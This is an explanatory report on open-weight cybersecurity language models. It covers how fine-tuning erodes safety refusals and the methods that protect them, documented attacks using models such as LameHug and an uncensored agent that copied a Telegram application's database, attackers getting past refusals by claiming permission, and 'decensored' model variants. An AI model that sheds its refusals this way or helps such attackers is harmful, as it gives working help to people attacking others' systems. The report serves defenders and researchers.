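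Builders of a model with public weights should report both scores with and without the system prompt. The scores with the prompt describe the model a careful customer will run. The scores without it are closer to what an attacker gets, and they also show whether the model learned in training to distinguish a request for ransomware from a question about ransomware.

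## Why does fine-tuning weaken refusals, and can builders prevent it?

Fine-tuning weakens refusals because it rewards a model only for reproducing the answers in its new training data. Researchers have found several ways to prevent most of the accidental loss, but they tested nearly all of these methods on mathematics, code or general questions. A method that preserves refusals can also make a model refuse legitimate requests.

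### What fine-tuning rewards

Suppose a builder fine-tunes a chat model on a question about which Windows programs start automatically, paired with a good answer. The model gives each token of that answer a probability, based on the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer, written P(answer | request). Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability, which is the same as lowering a quantity called the loss:

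task loss = the sum, over all training pairs, of −log P(answer | request)

A training pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the model is nearly certain to write the given answer, and adds more as that answer becomes less likely.

The fine-tuning loss sums over only the requests in the new data. If none of those requests is for ransomware, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses to write it.

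The weights that produce a model's refusals also contribute to many other answers, so a change that improves answers about Windows can also change the response to a request for ransomware. If the change weakens the refusal, nothing in the task loss corrects it.

The same is true of everything else the new data leaves out, so an explanation also has to account for why refusals often suffer much more than other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests then complied with up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

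### Early evidence of accidental loss

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular collections of harmless requests and answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received a 5, the most harmful score, before and after one pass over the fine-tuning data.

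| Model | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Fine-tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest after fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly. Malware and fraud are among the subjects where a security model most needs to keep its refusals.

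Llama also lost more of its safety when the researchers made larger adjustments to the weights at each step, or calculated each adjustment from fewer examples. A builder's choice of training settings can therefore do unnecessary damage even when the data is harmless.

Cisco later found a similar loss in versions of Llama-2-7B adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. Its figure of "22 times" is a ratio of odds. The share of responses scoring above 1 for harm, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.6% to about 27%, roughly 17 times the original share. The original model gave only about four such responses to 250 prompts, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

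Cisco suggested that safety training leaves harmful answers in a model but makes them less likely by steering the model towards other responses. Fine-tuning may disturb that steering. Later research has looked for where this happens.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* applies this idea to refusals, treating safety training as the first task and the builder's data as the second. Its main evidence is that methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals. Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, but to fewer than 1% when the researchers repeated some of the old safety examples during that training.

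This is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence for the explanation, because training a model on refusals would probably strengthen them whatever had weakened them.

Forgetting also doesn't explain why refusals disappear so quickly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions two possible reasons from earlier research. Safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of an answer, so little has to change before the model complies. Or the model may revert towards what it learned in pretraining, which involved far more text than safety training.

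Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that fine-tuning weakens refusals partly because of their wording. When they sent Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, half of its responses began with "I cannot provide information". Among its responses to 1,000 normal requests, the most common opening accounted for only about 1%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to give a fixed refusal to every harmful request and another to give an unrelated fixed sentence. Each learned its sentence within about 100 training steps. A model can apparently learn a stock refusal like any other fixed reply, without connecting it to why a particular request is harmful. They call such a refusal an outlier because it differs so much from the rest of the model's writing, and they expect later training to overwrite it easily.

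### Changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Certain patterns in these numbers, often called features, are linked to refusing. Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to these features.

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals because refusal shares features with other behavior that fine-tuning changes. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text, contribute to both refusals and false statements. Training a model to give correct answers weakens the influence of these heads, which also weakens refusals.

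To test the link between truthfulness and safety, researchers pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity towards truthful answers. At the strongest setting, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A weaker setting raised the truthfulness score only to 15.6% and unsafe answers to 2.2%. The two seem to be connected, though such a strong push may have disrupted the model in other ways too.

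*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes the weakening of refusals as a geometric change. A feature can be thought of as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and several related directions make up a region associated with refusal. During fine-tuning, harmful requests activated that region less and less, and the region shifted. Attacks succeeded more often as these changes grew. The main measurements come from a stress test with deliberately harmful training data, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a builder trains on harmless answers.

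Guo and colleagues reached a different conclusion using harmless data. They examined which words each layer of the model favored at the start of an answer. After fine-tuning, words that begin a refusal still gained support in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more, so the model's remaining tendency to refuse no longer determined what it wrote.

They traced the change mainly to the last layers. In the final layer, by one mathematical measure, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. This could explain why refusals collapse while the model keeps its knowledge. It also fits the finding that a few safety examples could restore refusals, since the model would not have to relearn what counts as harmful.

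Both accounts may be right. Harmful training data directly trains a model not to refuse, and might damage features that harmless data leaves intact. The difference matters to builders because repairing the last step is probably easier than rebuilding the features it depends on.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the harm by pushing the weights in directions that conflict with safety. Examples with strong conflict, examples with little conflict and a random selection all did similar damage. Removing suspicious examples from a data set may therefore not be enough to protect a model.

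### When safety and capability conflict

Some requests create a direct contradiction between safety training and a builder's data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed this mathematically. They start from training that pursues both goals at once:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The safety loss has the same form as the task loss, but its pairs come from a set of safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the safety loss counts, and when it is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

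Suppose the security data and the safety data ask how malware survives a restart equally often, but the security data gives a full answer and the safety data gives a refusal. If λ is the weight on the safety loss, the total loss is lowest when the model answers with probability 1 / (1 + λ). The model then answers half the time when λ is 1 and one time in five when λ is 4. No value of λ fits both sets of data, so the model answers or refuses the same question at random.

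Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In their model, the capability lost by adding the safety term is at most λ times the total disagreement on requests that appear in both sets. If the sets share no requests, this limit is zero and a builder can have both safety and capability.

The proof assumes an ideal model that can learn the right answers for each set exactly. Real models generalize from one request to similar ones, so they can lose refusals after training on mathematics even though the safety data contains no mathematics problems. The experiments also provide only indirect evidence about refusals, because the researchers used a general collection of instructions instead of safety data.

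### Does security data do more damage than mathematics?

Of these explanations, the trade-off theory most clearly predicts that security data should weaken refusals more than mathematics data does. Safety data and security data both contain questions about malware, phishing and intrusion, but often call for opposite responses. If simple forgetting is the cause, the damage depends on what the new data leaves out, and Guo and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples made little difference. Security data might also alter the features linked to refusal more than mathematics data does, but the papers on those features did not test this.

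*Safety Offset Learning* gives another reason to expect more damage from security training than from mathematics training. Training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it comply with harmful ones. Security builders often want this kind of training to reduce over-refusal. Mathematics training involves much less of this because models rarely refuse school mathematics problems.

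Comparisons between other subjects show that subject matter is not the only influence on how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests. The figure was 46.4% after training on 10,000 programming examples, even though programming is closer to writing malware, and 6.2% after training on 5,000 film reviews, which the model only had to label as positive or negative. Practice in writing full answers may matter as much as the subject.

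The format of the training answers also affects safety. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 on medical questions, and the share of plain harmful questions that it answered unsafely rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. When another Llama model first rewrote the medical answers as clearly structured lists, the share was only 4.5%. Earlier research had found that lists tended to weaken safety. One explanation for the difference is that the rewriting brought the answers closer to Llama-3's usual style, so the model had less to learn. But reformatted programming answers made the Chinese model Qwen2 slightly less safe on the same questions.

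A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on security data and another on the same amount of mathematics data, with answers of similar length and format. None of these papers reports such a test, so the prediction about security data is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest way to protect refusals is to collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals and train on them alongside the security material. This lowers the total loss described above, and the builder sets λ by choosing how many safety examples to include or how heavily to weight each one.

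Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. After training on Alpaca alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of response to 31.8% of requests. Adding 250 safety examples reduced this to 21.8%, and 500 reduced it to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, so adding more did not bring the model back to its original 5.5%.

A method called dark experience replay did much better in *Unforgotten Safety*. Before fine-tuning, it records the scores that the safety-trained model gives to possible next tokens when refusing harmful requests. During fine-tuning, the model is also trained to match those scores, which contain more information than the text of a refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* used only 250 safety examples with the 5,000 mathematics problems.

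The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Learning without forgetting is a different method, which the next part describes. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced a tenth of the mathematics data with harmful examples.

| Training method | Unsafe answers, mathematics only | Unsafe answers, 10% harmful data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
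| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Dark experience replay preserved refusals, but the model also refused about one in seven harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The comparison doesn't include the model's refusal rate on these requests before fine-tuning, so some of the refusals may predate it. The 1.3% rate after ordinary fine-tuning is not a sensible target, because that model refused almost nothing.

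Which examples were replayed could explain some of the over-refusal. The original safety training used 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that resembled them, but the researchers describe dark experience replay as storing only harmful requests with refusals. Replaying some of the harmless requests too might help the model keep telling the two apart. For a security model, these could include questions about how ransomware encrypts files or why a suspicious script contacts a particular server.

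Whitehat and Sentinel were trained on security data mixed with refusals, but neither team reports training a version without the refusals, so it is unclear how much refusal behavior the mixing preserved. Builders also have to remove contradictions between the security and safety data before mixing them. If a question is answered in the security data and refused in the safety data, adding more of both will not teach the model which to do.

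### Limiting what training can change

Builders can also try to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. The simplest version adds a penalty for moving the weights:

total loss = task loss + λ × (distance from the original weights)²

Limiting how much fine-tuning changes a model preserves its refusals, but the model also learns less. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of limit reduced capability more than training with a safety loss did.

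A more selective method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights matter most to safety and penalizes changes to them. It worked poorly in *Unforgotten Safety*. After training on mathematics, the model gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. After training on code, the unsafe-answer rate was 8.7%, but the model solved only 8.5% of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

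Many builders already limit changes to the model to save memory. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals but protected them less as the amount of data grew. The model that gave 66.0% unsafe answers after mathematics training was also fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA is therefore not reliable protection for a builder with tens of thousands of security examples.

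Learning without forgetting restricts the last layer's output instead of the model's weights. For each new training request, it penalizes differences from the output that layer produced before fine-tuning. It needs no safety examples, and of the two protective methods in the table, it has by far the better balance, with few unsafe answers and little over-refusal.

With this method, unsafe answers rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the share of harmful examples in the training data increased from a tenth to a fifth. This weakness is especially relevant to security because a data set about attacks may contain a much larger share of material that the original model treats as harmful. The method would constrain the model's internal response to that material to stay the same, while the task loss would push it to change.

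Two of the papers on refusal features propose protecting those features directly. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate each change to the weights as usual, then remove the part that would affect refusal. After ordinary full fine-tuning on common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 9.23% of harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. With their method the figure was 0.58%, close to the original model's 0.77%. LoRA alone, a simpler method, gave some of the improvement, with a figure of 2.88%. Their method averaged 75.1% across seven tests of ability, compared with 76.4% for LoRA.

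Asif and Amiri instead add a penalty whenever training moves the model's internal numbers along the refusal directions. In their harmful stress test, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded no more than 2% of the time, compared with 69% to 75% after ordinary LoRA training. However, their method reduced accuracy more than the method of Mahmoud and colleagues did. The model scored 67.0% on school mathematics, compared with 76.0% after LoRA training.

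Neither paper's main results cover over-refusal or training on security data, and both could cause trouble. If the original model wrongly refuses to analyze malware, the same features may also make it refuse to write malware. Protecting those features would then preserve the mistake along with the safeguard, even though the builder may have started fine-tuning to correct that mistake.

Another way to move a fine-tuned model back toward the original is to merge the two, as Trend Micro did with Primus, which was trained on security data, and Meta's original model. *Unforgotten Safety* tested a different kind of merging, which cut unsafe answers after mathematics training from 66.0% to 16.0%. It was less effective than replaying safety examples, and the model also did worse at programming.

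### Making refusals last longer

A builder that starts from a base model can choose how to write the refusals. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing stock phrases with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful and suggest something safer. They call this method Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST).

They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, with either fixed refusals or NEST responses as the answers to the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful responses on AdvBench before and after this fine-tuning.

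| Base model | Trained with fixed refusals | Trained with NEST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained with NEST were safer at both stages, but much of the advantage existed before the second round. Llama lost clearly less safety with NEST, with a rise of 25.5 percentage points instead of 38.0. Mistral's two increases were nearly the same, and Qwen's was slightly larger with NEST. The results are stronger evidence for writing better refusals than for the claim that such refusals are harder to forget.

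NEST did not increase over-refusal. On harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the Llama model trained with NEST refused about as often as the version trained with fixed refusals. NEST again kept more refusals when the researchers repeated the second round with mathematics data, but they did not test security data. Even with NEST, more than half of the responses to harmful requests were harmful after the second round, so a builder would still need to protect refusals during later training.

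### Rewording the security data

ElZemity and colleagues, the Kent group, changed the security data itself. They kept the technical content of each request and answer but had DeepSeek-R1 add warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that they could run locally, and it did not refuse to process the material.

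They then fine-tuned the same four models on the reworded pairs and repeated their tests. Mistral 7B now failed 6.3% of the prompt-injection tests, compared with 68.7% after fine-tuning on the original pairs and 9.1% before any fine-tuning. In the category that includes requests for malware, it failed 11.9% of the tests, also slightly fewer than before any fine-tuning. Only misinformation remained worse than in the original models, which is unsurprising because legal warnings are unlikely to make a model's facts more accurate. Mistral, for example, failed 20.8% of the misinformation tests, compared with 16.0% originally.

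Only this method has a published comparison of safety before and after training on security data, with and without the protection. The recovery is surprisingly complete, given that the training data still describes attacks. There are several possible reasons, with different consequences for a builder.

The models may have learned to recognize harmful purposes and decline to help, which is what a builder would want, or they may have learned to attach a warning to everything. If some of the tests treat cautious wording as a sign of safety, a model could pass them while still giving instructions for an attack. HarmBench would be a useful check because it fails such answers. DeepSeek-R1 may also have removed useful detail while rewording the answers, although the researchers say they checked the results for completeness.

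The models could also have become too cautious. After training on the reworded pairs, Mistral finished the tests in 65 minutes, slightly faster than the original model. ElZemity and colleagues suggest that quick refusals explain the original models' speed. If they also explain Mistral's speed here, refusals may have become common again. That would be good for harmful requests, but they did not measure whether the models also wrongly refused legitimate ones. They say the method preserves technical usefulness but report no test of the models' security knowledge after training on the reworded pairs.

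A builder could try the method with few resources and fill these gaps by testing the finished model on ordinary defensive questions. The rewording also avoids the contradiction in mixed data, which teaches a model both to answer a question and to refuse it. With reworded data, the model can learn to answer the question carefully.

### Why prevention stops only accidents

The safety loss, the replayed examples and the limits on movement apply only during the builder's own training. Anyone who fine-tunes the published weights chooses new examples and a new loss, and can leave all these protections out.

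A company might unintentionally weaken a security model's refusals by fine-tuning it on the company's incident reports, just as Qi and colleagues weakened refusals by fine-tuning on harmless data. NEST changes the model's weights, but its refusals also weakened badly under ordinary training. None of these methods prevents a user from deliberately training the refusals away.

Prevention is still worthwhile for a builder that wants its released model to refuse certain requests, and for customers who use that model unchanged. Customers who fine-tune the model should use the same protections and retest it for harmful compliance and over-refusal, because the builder's published scores no longer apply to their copy.

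## Have open security models been reused for attacks?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attack using WhiteRabbitNeo or its successor, Deep Hat. Criminals have discussed WhiteRabbitNeo on forums, and people have published altered versions of it and of Cisco's base model. But forum posts show only interest, and an altered model may be meant for authorized testing. The attacks that investigators can link to a particular open-weight model involve general-purpose models.

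### WhiteRabbitNeo's reputation among criminals

The most direct claim comes from Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, whose 2025 *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* described WhiteRabbitNeo as "popular among cybercriminals". Talos gave no source for this. It printed a sample of the model's output, apparently generated by Talos, but mentioned no forum post, user or victim connected with the model.

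Talos follows criminal forums and may have seen evidence that it did not publish. But it wrote in the same review that uncensored models are of limited use to criminals because the better ones need powerful hardware, and that many criminals jailbreak mainstream models instead. WhiteRabbitNeo could still be popular with the minority who run their own models.

*The proliferation and evolution of AI-powered hacking tools* (2026), by the South Korean security company AhnLab, also lists WhiteRabbitNeo alongside Llama 2 Uncensored and other models that people can run locally and that are hard to track. AhnLab describes several real attacks but connects none to WhiteRabbitNeo. In one, attackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code stole 65,000 credentials. Several of the malicious programs it describes sent requests to Google's Gemini.

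The best evidence of criminal interest comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models, and 32 of the 16,106 listings they collected concerned such models. Criminals on these forums had mentioned whiterabbitneo.com, which offered a hosted version of WhiteRabbitNeo. The researchers do not report what anyone did with it.

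They also class the WhiteRabbitNeo site as a malicious service, one of ten web applications for hacking and writing malicious code. They base this classification on what an application offers, not on who used it or for what. The site's home page suggested questions about carrying out attacks, but a penetration tester might ask the same questions.

Kindo's Andy Manoske told SecurityWeek in 2024 that it would be naive to assume adversaries were not already developing purely offensive AI. He gave this as a reason for building WhiteRabbitNeo, but the article gives no example of a purely offensive model built by adversaries. SecurityWeek noted that there was still little evidence of AI-written malware in real attacks.

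### Attacks with other models

Offensive use of models without security tuning is better documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug that sends requests to a language model while it runs. A month later the security company ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that works similarly. In 2026 Cisco Talos described an attacker who used an AI agent against small applications that run inside Telegram.

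| Case | Model | Where the model ran | Real attack or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Remotely, through Hugging Face | Real attack |
| PromptLock | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Locally | Research prototype |
| Telegram applications | An uncensored model that Talos does not name | Not stated | Real attack |

The attackers sent LameHug to Ukrainian government bodies in messages disguised as ministry emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. The malware gathered information about each computer and copied documents from it. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a notice from Ukraine's state cybersecurity agency, SSSCIP, reports that CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services.

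The LameHug malware is clear evidence that attackers have used an open-weight model. However, it sent its requests to an outside service, which could have recorded them or cut off access.

Alibaba's model is an ordinary coding assistant from the same family as the model Kindo used to build Deep Hat V1. Neither account mentions any attempt to weaken the model's refusals, and the attackers may not have needed to. Administrators routinely ask for commands that list a computer's programs or find its documents, so a model is unlikely to refuse such requests.

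PromptLock came from academic research and is not evidence of criminal use. ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware but stressed that it had not seen the program in an actual attack, Infosecurity Magazine reported. ESET knew of it from samples submitted to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. The samples came from researchers at New York University who were studying whether a language model could run a whole ransomware attack without a human operator, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025).

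Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes the first examples of malware of this kind as "still nascent and operationally limited".

The Telegram case is the strongest evidence that a model without refusals helped a real attacker. The Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a mainstream model to look for weaknesses in an application. After switching to an uncensored model, the attacker had the agent work through a list of targets by itself. The agent copied at least one application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

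Talos does not name the uncensored model. It could have been security-tuned, though nothing in the account indicates that, and it could have been a hosted service instead of a downloaded model.

Most of the attackers Talos studied did not need to switch models. They usually told a mainstream model that they owned the target or had permission to test it, and the model complied. By contrast, OpenAI's closed models carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face during a test.

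### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

When an attacker runs a downloaded copy of WhiteRabbitNeo, no provider has a record of the prompts. ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) makes this point about local models in general. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports growing criminal interest in open models and lists this lack of oversight as one of their attractions.

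An attack rarely reveals which model the attacker used. AhnLab describes an exploit from May 2026 that someone probably wrote with AI, judging by its tutorial-style comments, invented severity score and tidy structure, but these features don't show which model it was.

LameHug and PromptLock were easier to trace because each program had to contact a model while running, so its code showed which model it used. An attacker who copies a model-written script into an attack leaves no such clue.

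Investigators' methods are also more likely to detect the use of hosted models. Talos based much of its 2026 report on logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini had left on the machines where attackers ran them, so it is unsurprising that many of its cases involved those tools. A local model can leave traces too. Talos recovered files from the Telegram attacker's agent, and a careless WhiteRabbitNeo user could be found in the same way.

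Attackers could use local security models many times without investigators identifying a single case. Suppose investigators have a 1 in 50 chance of identifying the model in each attack that involves one. The chance that they would identify no cases is about 67% after twenty attacks and falls to about 2% after two hundred.

The one-in-fifty rate is invented, and the real rate is unknown. But the example shows why the lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against widespread use than against occasional use. The example is no reason to assume that such attacks have happened.

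### Which models criminals prefer

Criminals' discussions provide some indirect evidence. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that forum users were shifting towards uncensored open-weight models. They wanted predictable models they could run privately, and many would accept weaker performance in return. Some threads rank the available models. ReliaQuest names Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which are general-purpose model families.

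People who sell AI services to criminals often rely on hosted models instead. ThreatDown found that several of these services depended on companies such as Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market of mostly repackaged models, some of them fine-tuned open-weight models, with much hype and fraud. Modern copies of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, are often interfaces to models such as Grok or Mixtral. One of these services could use a security-tuned model, but Rapid7 does not name any such model.

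Some criminals want the hosted models that AI companies reserve for vetted defenders. ReliaQuest found a forum user who called such access "the only stable option", and a seller who advertised accounts for $140 and later for up to $600. ReliaQuest could not fully verify these offers. If people are paying those prices, they evidently don't consider a free security model an adequate substitute.

Criminals have also promoted security software made for legitimate testing. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes an April 2026 forum post about Metatron, a free penetration-testing assistant that uses a language model on the user's own machine. The poster encouraged others to explore malicious uses of legitimate AI tools. This is close to the reuse that builders of open security models worry about, but Sophos did not verify what the tool could do and reports no attack with it. Other forum members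 dismissed AI and advised people to rely on their own skills.

ReliaQuest, Rapid7 and Sophos do not mention Foundation-Sec, Primus or Lily. This suggests that these models are not prominent in criminal discussions, but it is little evidence of whether anyone has used them. The companies were surveying a market rather than investigating particular security models, and attackers need not disclose which model they run locally.

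### Altered versions on Hugging Face

Public model sites provide firmer evidence that people modify security models. On Hugging Face, the developer sahilempire offers *RedSec-7B v1.1*, an adapter for WhiteRabbitNeo 2.5. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a user loads alongside the original model. The developer trained it on a small collection of attack payloads (the code or commands that an attack delivers to its target) and published that collection too. The adapter is about 46 megabytes, so it is easy to share, but it does not work without a copy of WhiteRabbitNeo.

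According to its developer, sahilempire, the adapter changes the style of answers but not the model's basic abilities. The answers are meant to be direct and to remind users to attack only authorized systems. The developer gives no test results to support this description.

The adapter is also meant only for authorized testing. Its existence shows that people build on WhiteRabbitNeo for offensive purposes, but not that they have committed a crime with it.

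Another Hugging Face user advertises a "greatly decensored" version of Foundation-Sec-8B, a base model that Cisco's Foundation AI team built for defensive security, although base models have few refusals to remove.

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 413 of which mentioned offensive cybersecurity in their tags or descriptions. The number of different security models is probably much smaller, because about three-quarters of the full set were compressed copies of other models. Lin and colleagues found the 413 by searching for keywords, so the count does not measure how well any of the models can carry out an attack.

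### What 22 million downloads measure

After the Hugging Face intrusion, SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reported that "guardrail-free" models on the site had been downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. The figure comes from ThreatDown, which sells security services, and SecureWorld warned that the company had a commercial interest in publishing it.

ThreatDown's account of its method supports the number. The company searched Hugging Face for model names containing one of five terms, including "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated". It found 15,865 uploads and merged the duplicates, which left 6,644 distinct models. It used Hugging Face's download counts for the 30 days up to July 4, 2026. But ThreatDown did not test whether the models had stopped refusing.

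WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

Most of these models are probably not meant for hacking. In the older collection that Lin and colleagues studied, offensive cybersecurity was mentioned for 3.6% of the uncensored models, unrestricted coding for 7%, and sexual or otherwise explicit role-play for about 30%. These are shares of models, not of downloads, and they may have changed since then.

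ThreatDown's count probably also leaves out the original releases of the main security models, WhiteRabbitNeo and Deep Hat, because neither name contains any of the five search terms.

Other download figures depend heavily on what counts as uncensored. Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads for Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone. It is an ordinary base model, which they include because it never had safeguards. Many of its users presumably wanted a starting point for their own training.

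Even an accurate count of downloads does not measure use in attacks. One person may download a model several times, automated software may fetch it repeatedly, and some copies may never run. ThreatDown found that criminal AI services largely rent mainstream models, so its 22 million figure is a poor measure of how often criminals use uncensored ones. A low count also does not show that a model is harmless, because an attacker needs to download it only once and can share copies without adding to the count.

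## How much could an open security model add to what attackers already have?

An open security model helps an attacker only if it adds something to the tools the attacker already has. Researchers call this addition marginal uplift. The existing tools include search engines, free exploit collections such as Metasploit, hosted chatbots and every other open-weight model. For the chance of a successful attack, the calculation is simple:

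marginal uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

Suppose an attacker would break into 5% of targets without AI, and 10% with either Deep Hat or a free general-purpose model. Deep Hat doubles the attacker's success rate compared with using no AI, but its marginal uplift is zero because the free model works just as well.

Attackers also care about cost, speed and secrecy, so an open model can be compared with their existing tools on those measures too. A weak model can still be worth using if it is cheaper or more private than a stronger one.

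### What attackers can already download

In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the new model with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had offered only to selected defenders.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages and asks for a complete working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Each model probably made ten attempts at each of 41 tasks, so GLM-5.3's successes could come from as few as five tasks.

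Mythos Preview is a demanding comparison. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic restricted it largely because it could turn a flaw into exploit primitives and combine those into a full attack. A primitive is a small forbidden ability, such as reading memory a program should not be able to reach.

In Anthropic's other benchmark, models had to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed every task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, which also reports the GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview results. GLM-5.2 failed every task too.

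A model tested on known flaws may remember the answer. In separate tests by the AI security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But memory cannot explain all of Anthropic's results. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took the model about a day and a researcher less than an hour.

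Z.ai's model is further behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, by Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Both scores are much higher than Anthropic's 12%, partly because Z.ai counted partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones, but public bodies have reached similar conclusions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by September 2026. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the best American ones, including some available only to vetted users. The research organization Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.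 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A gap of a few months can still make a large practical difference. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, such as getting into a protected service and then moving to other machines. The model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

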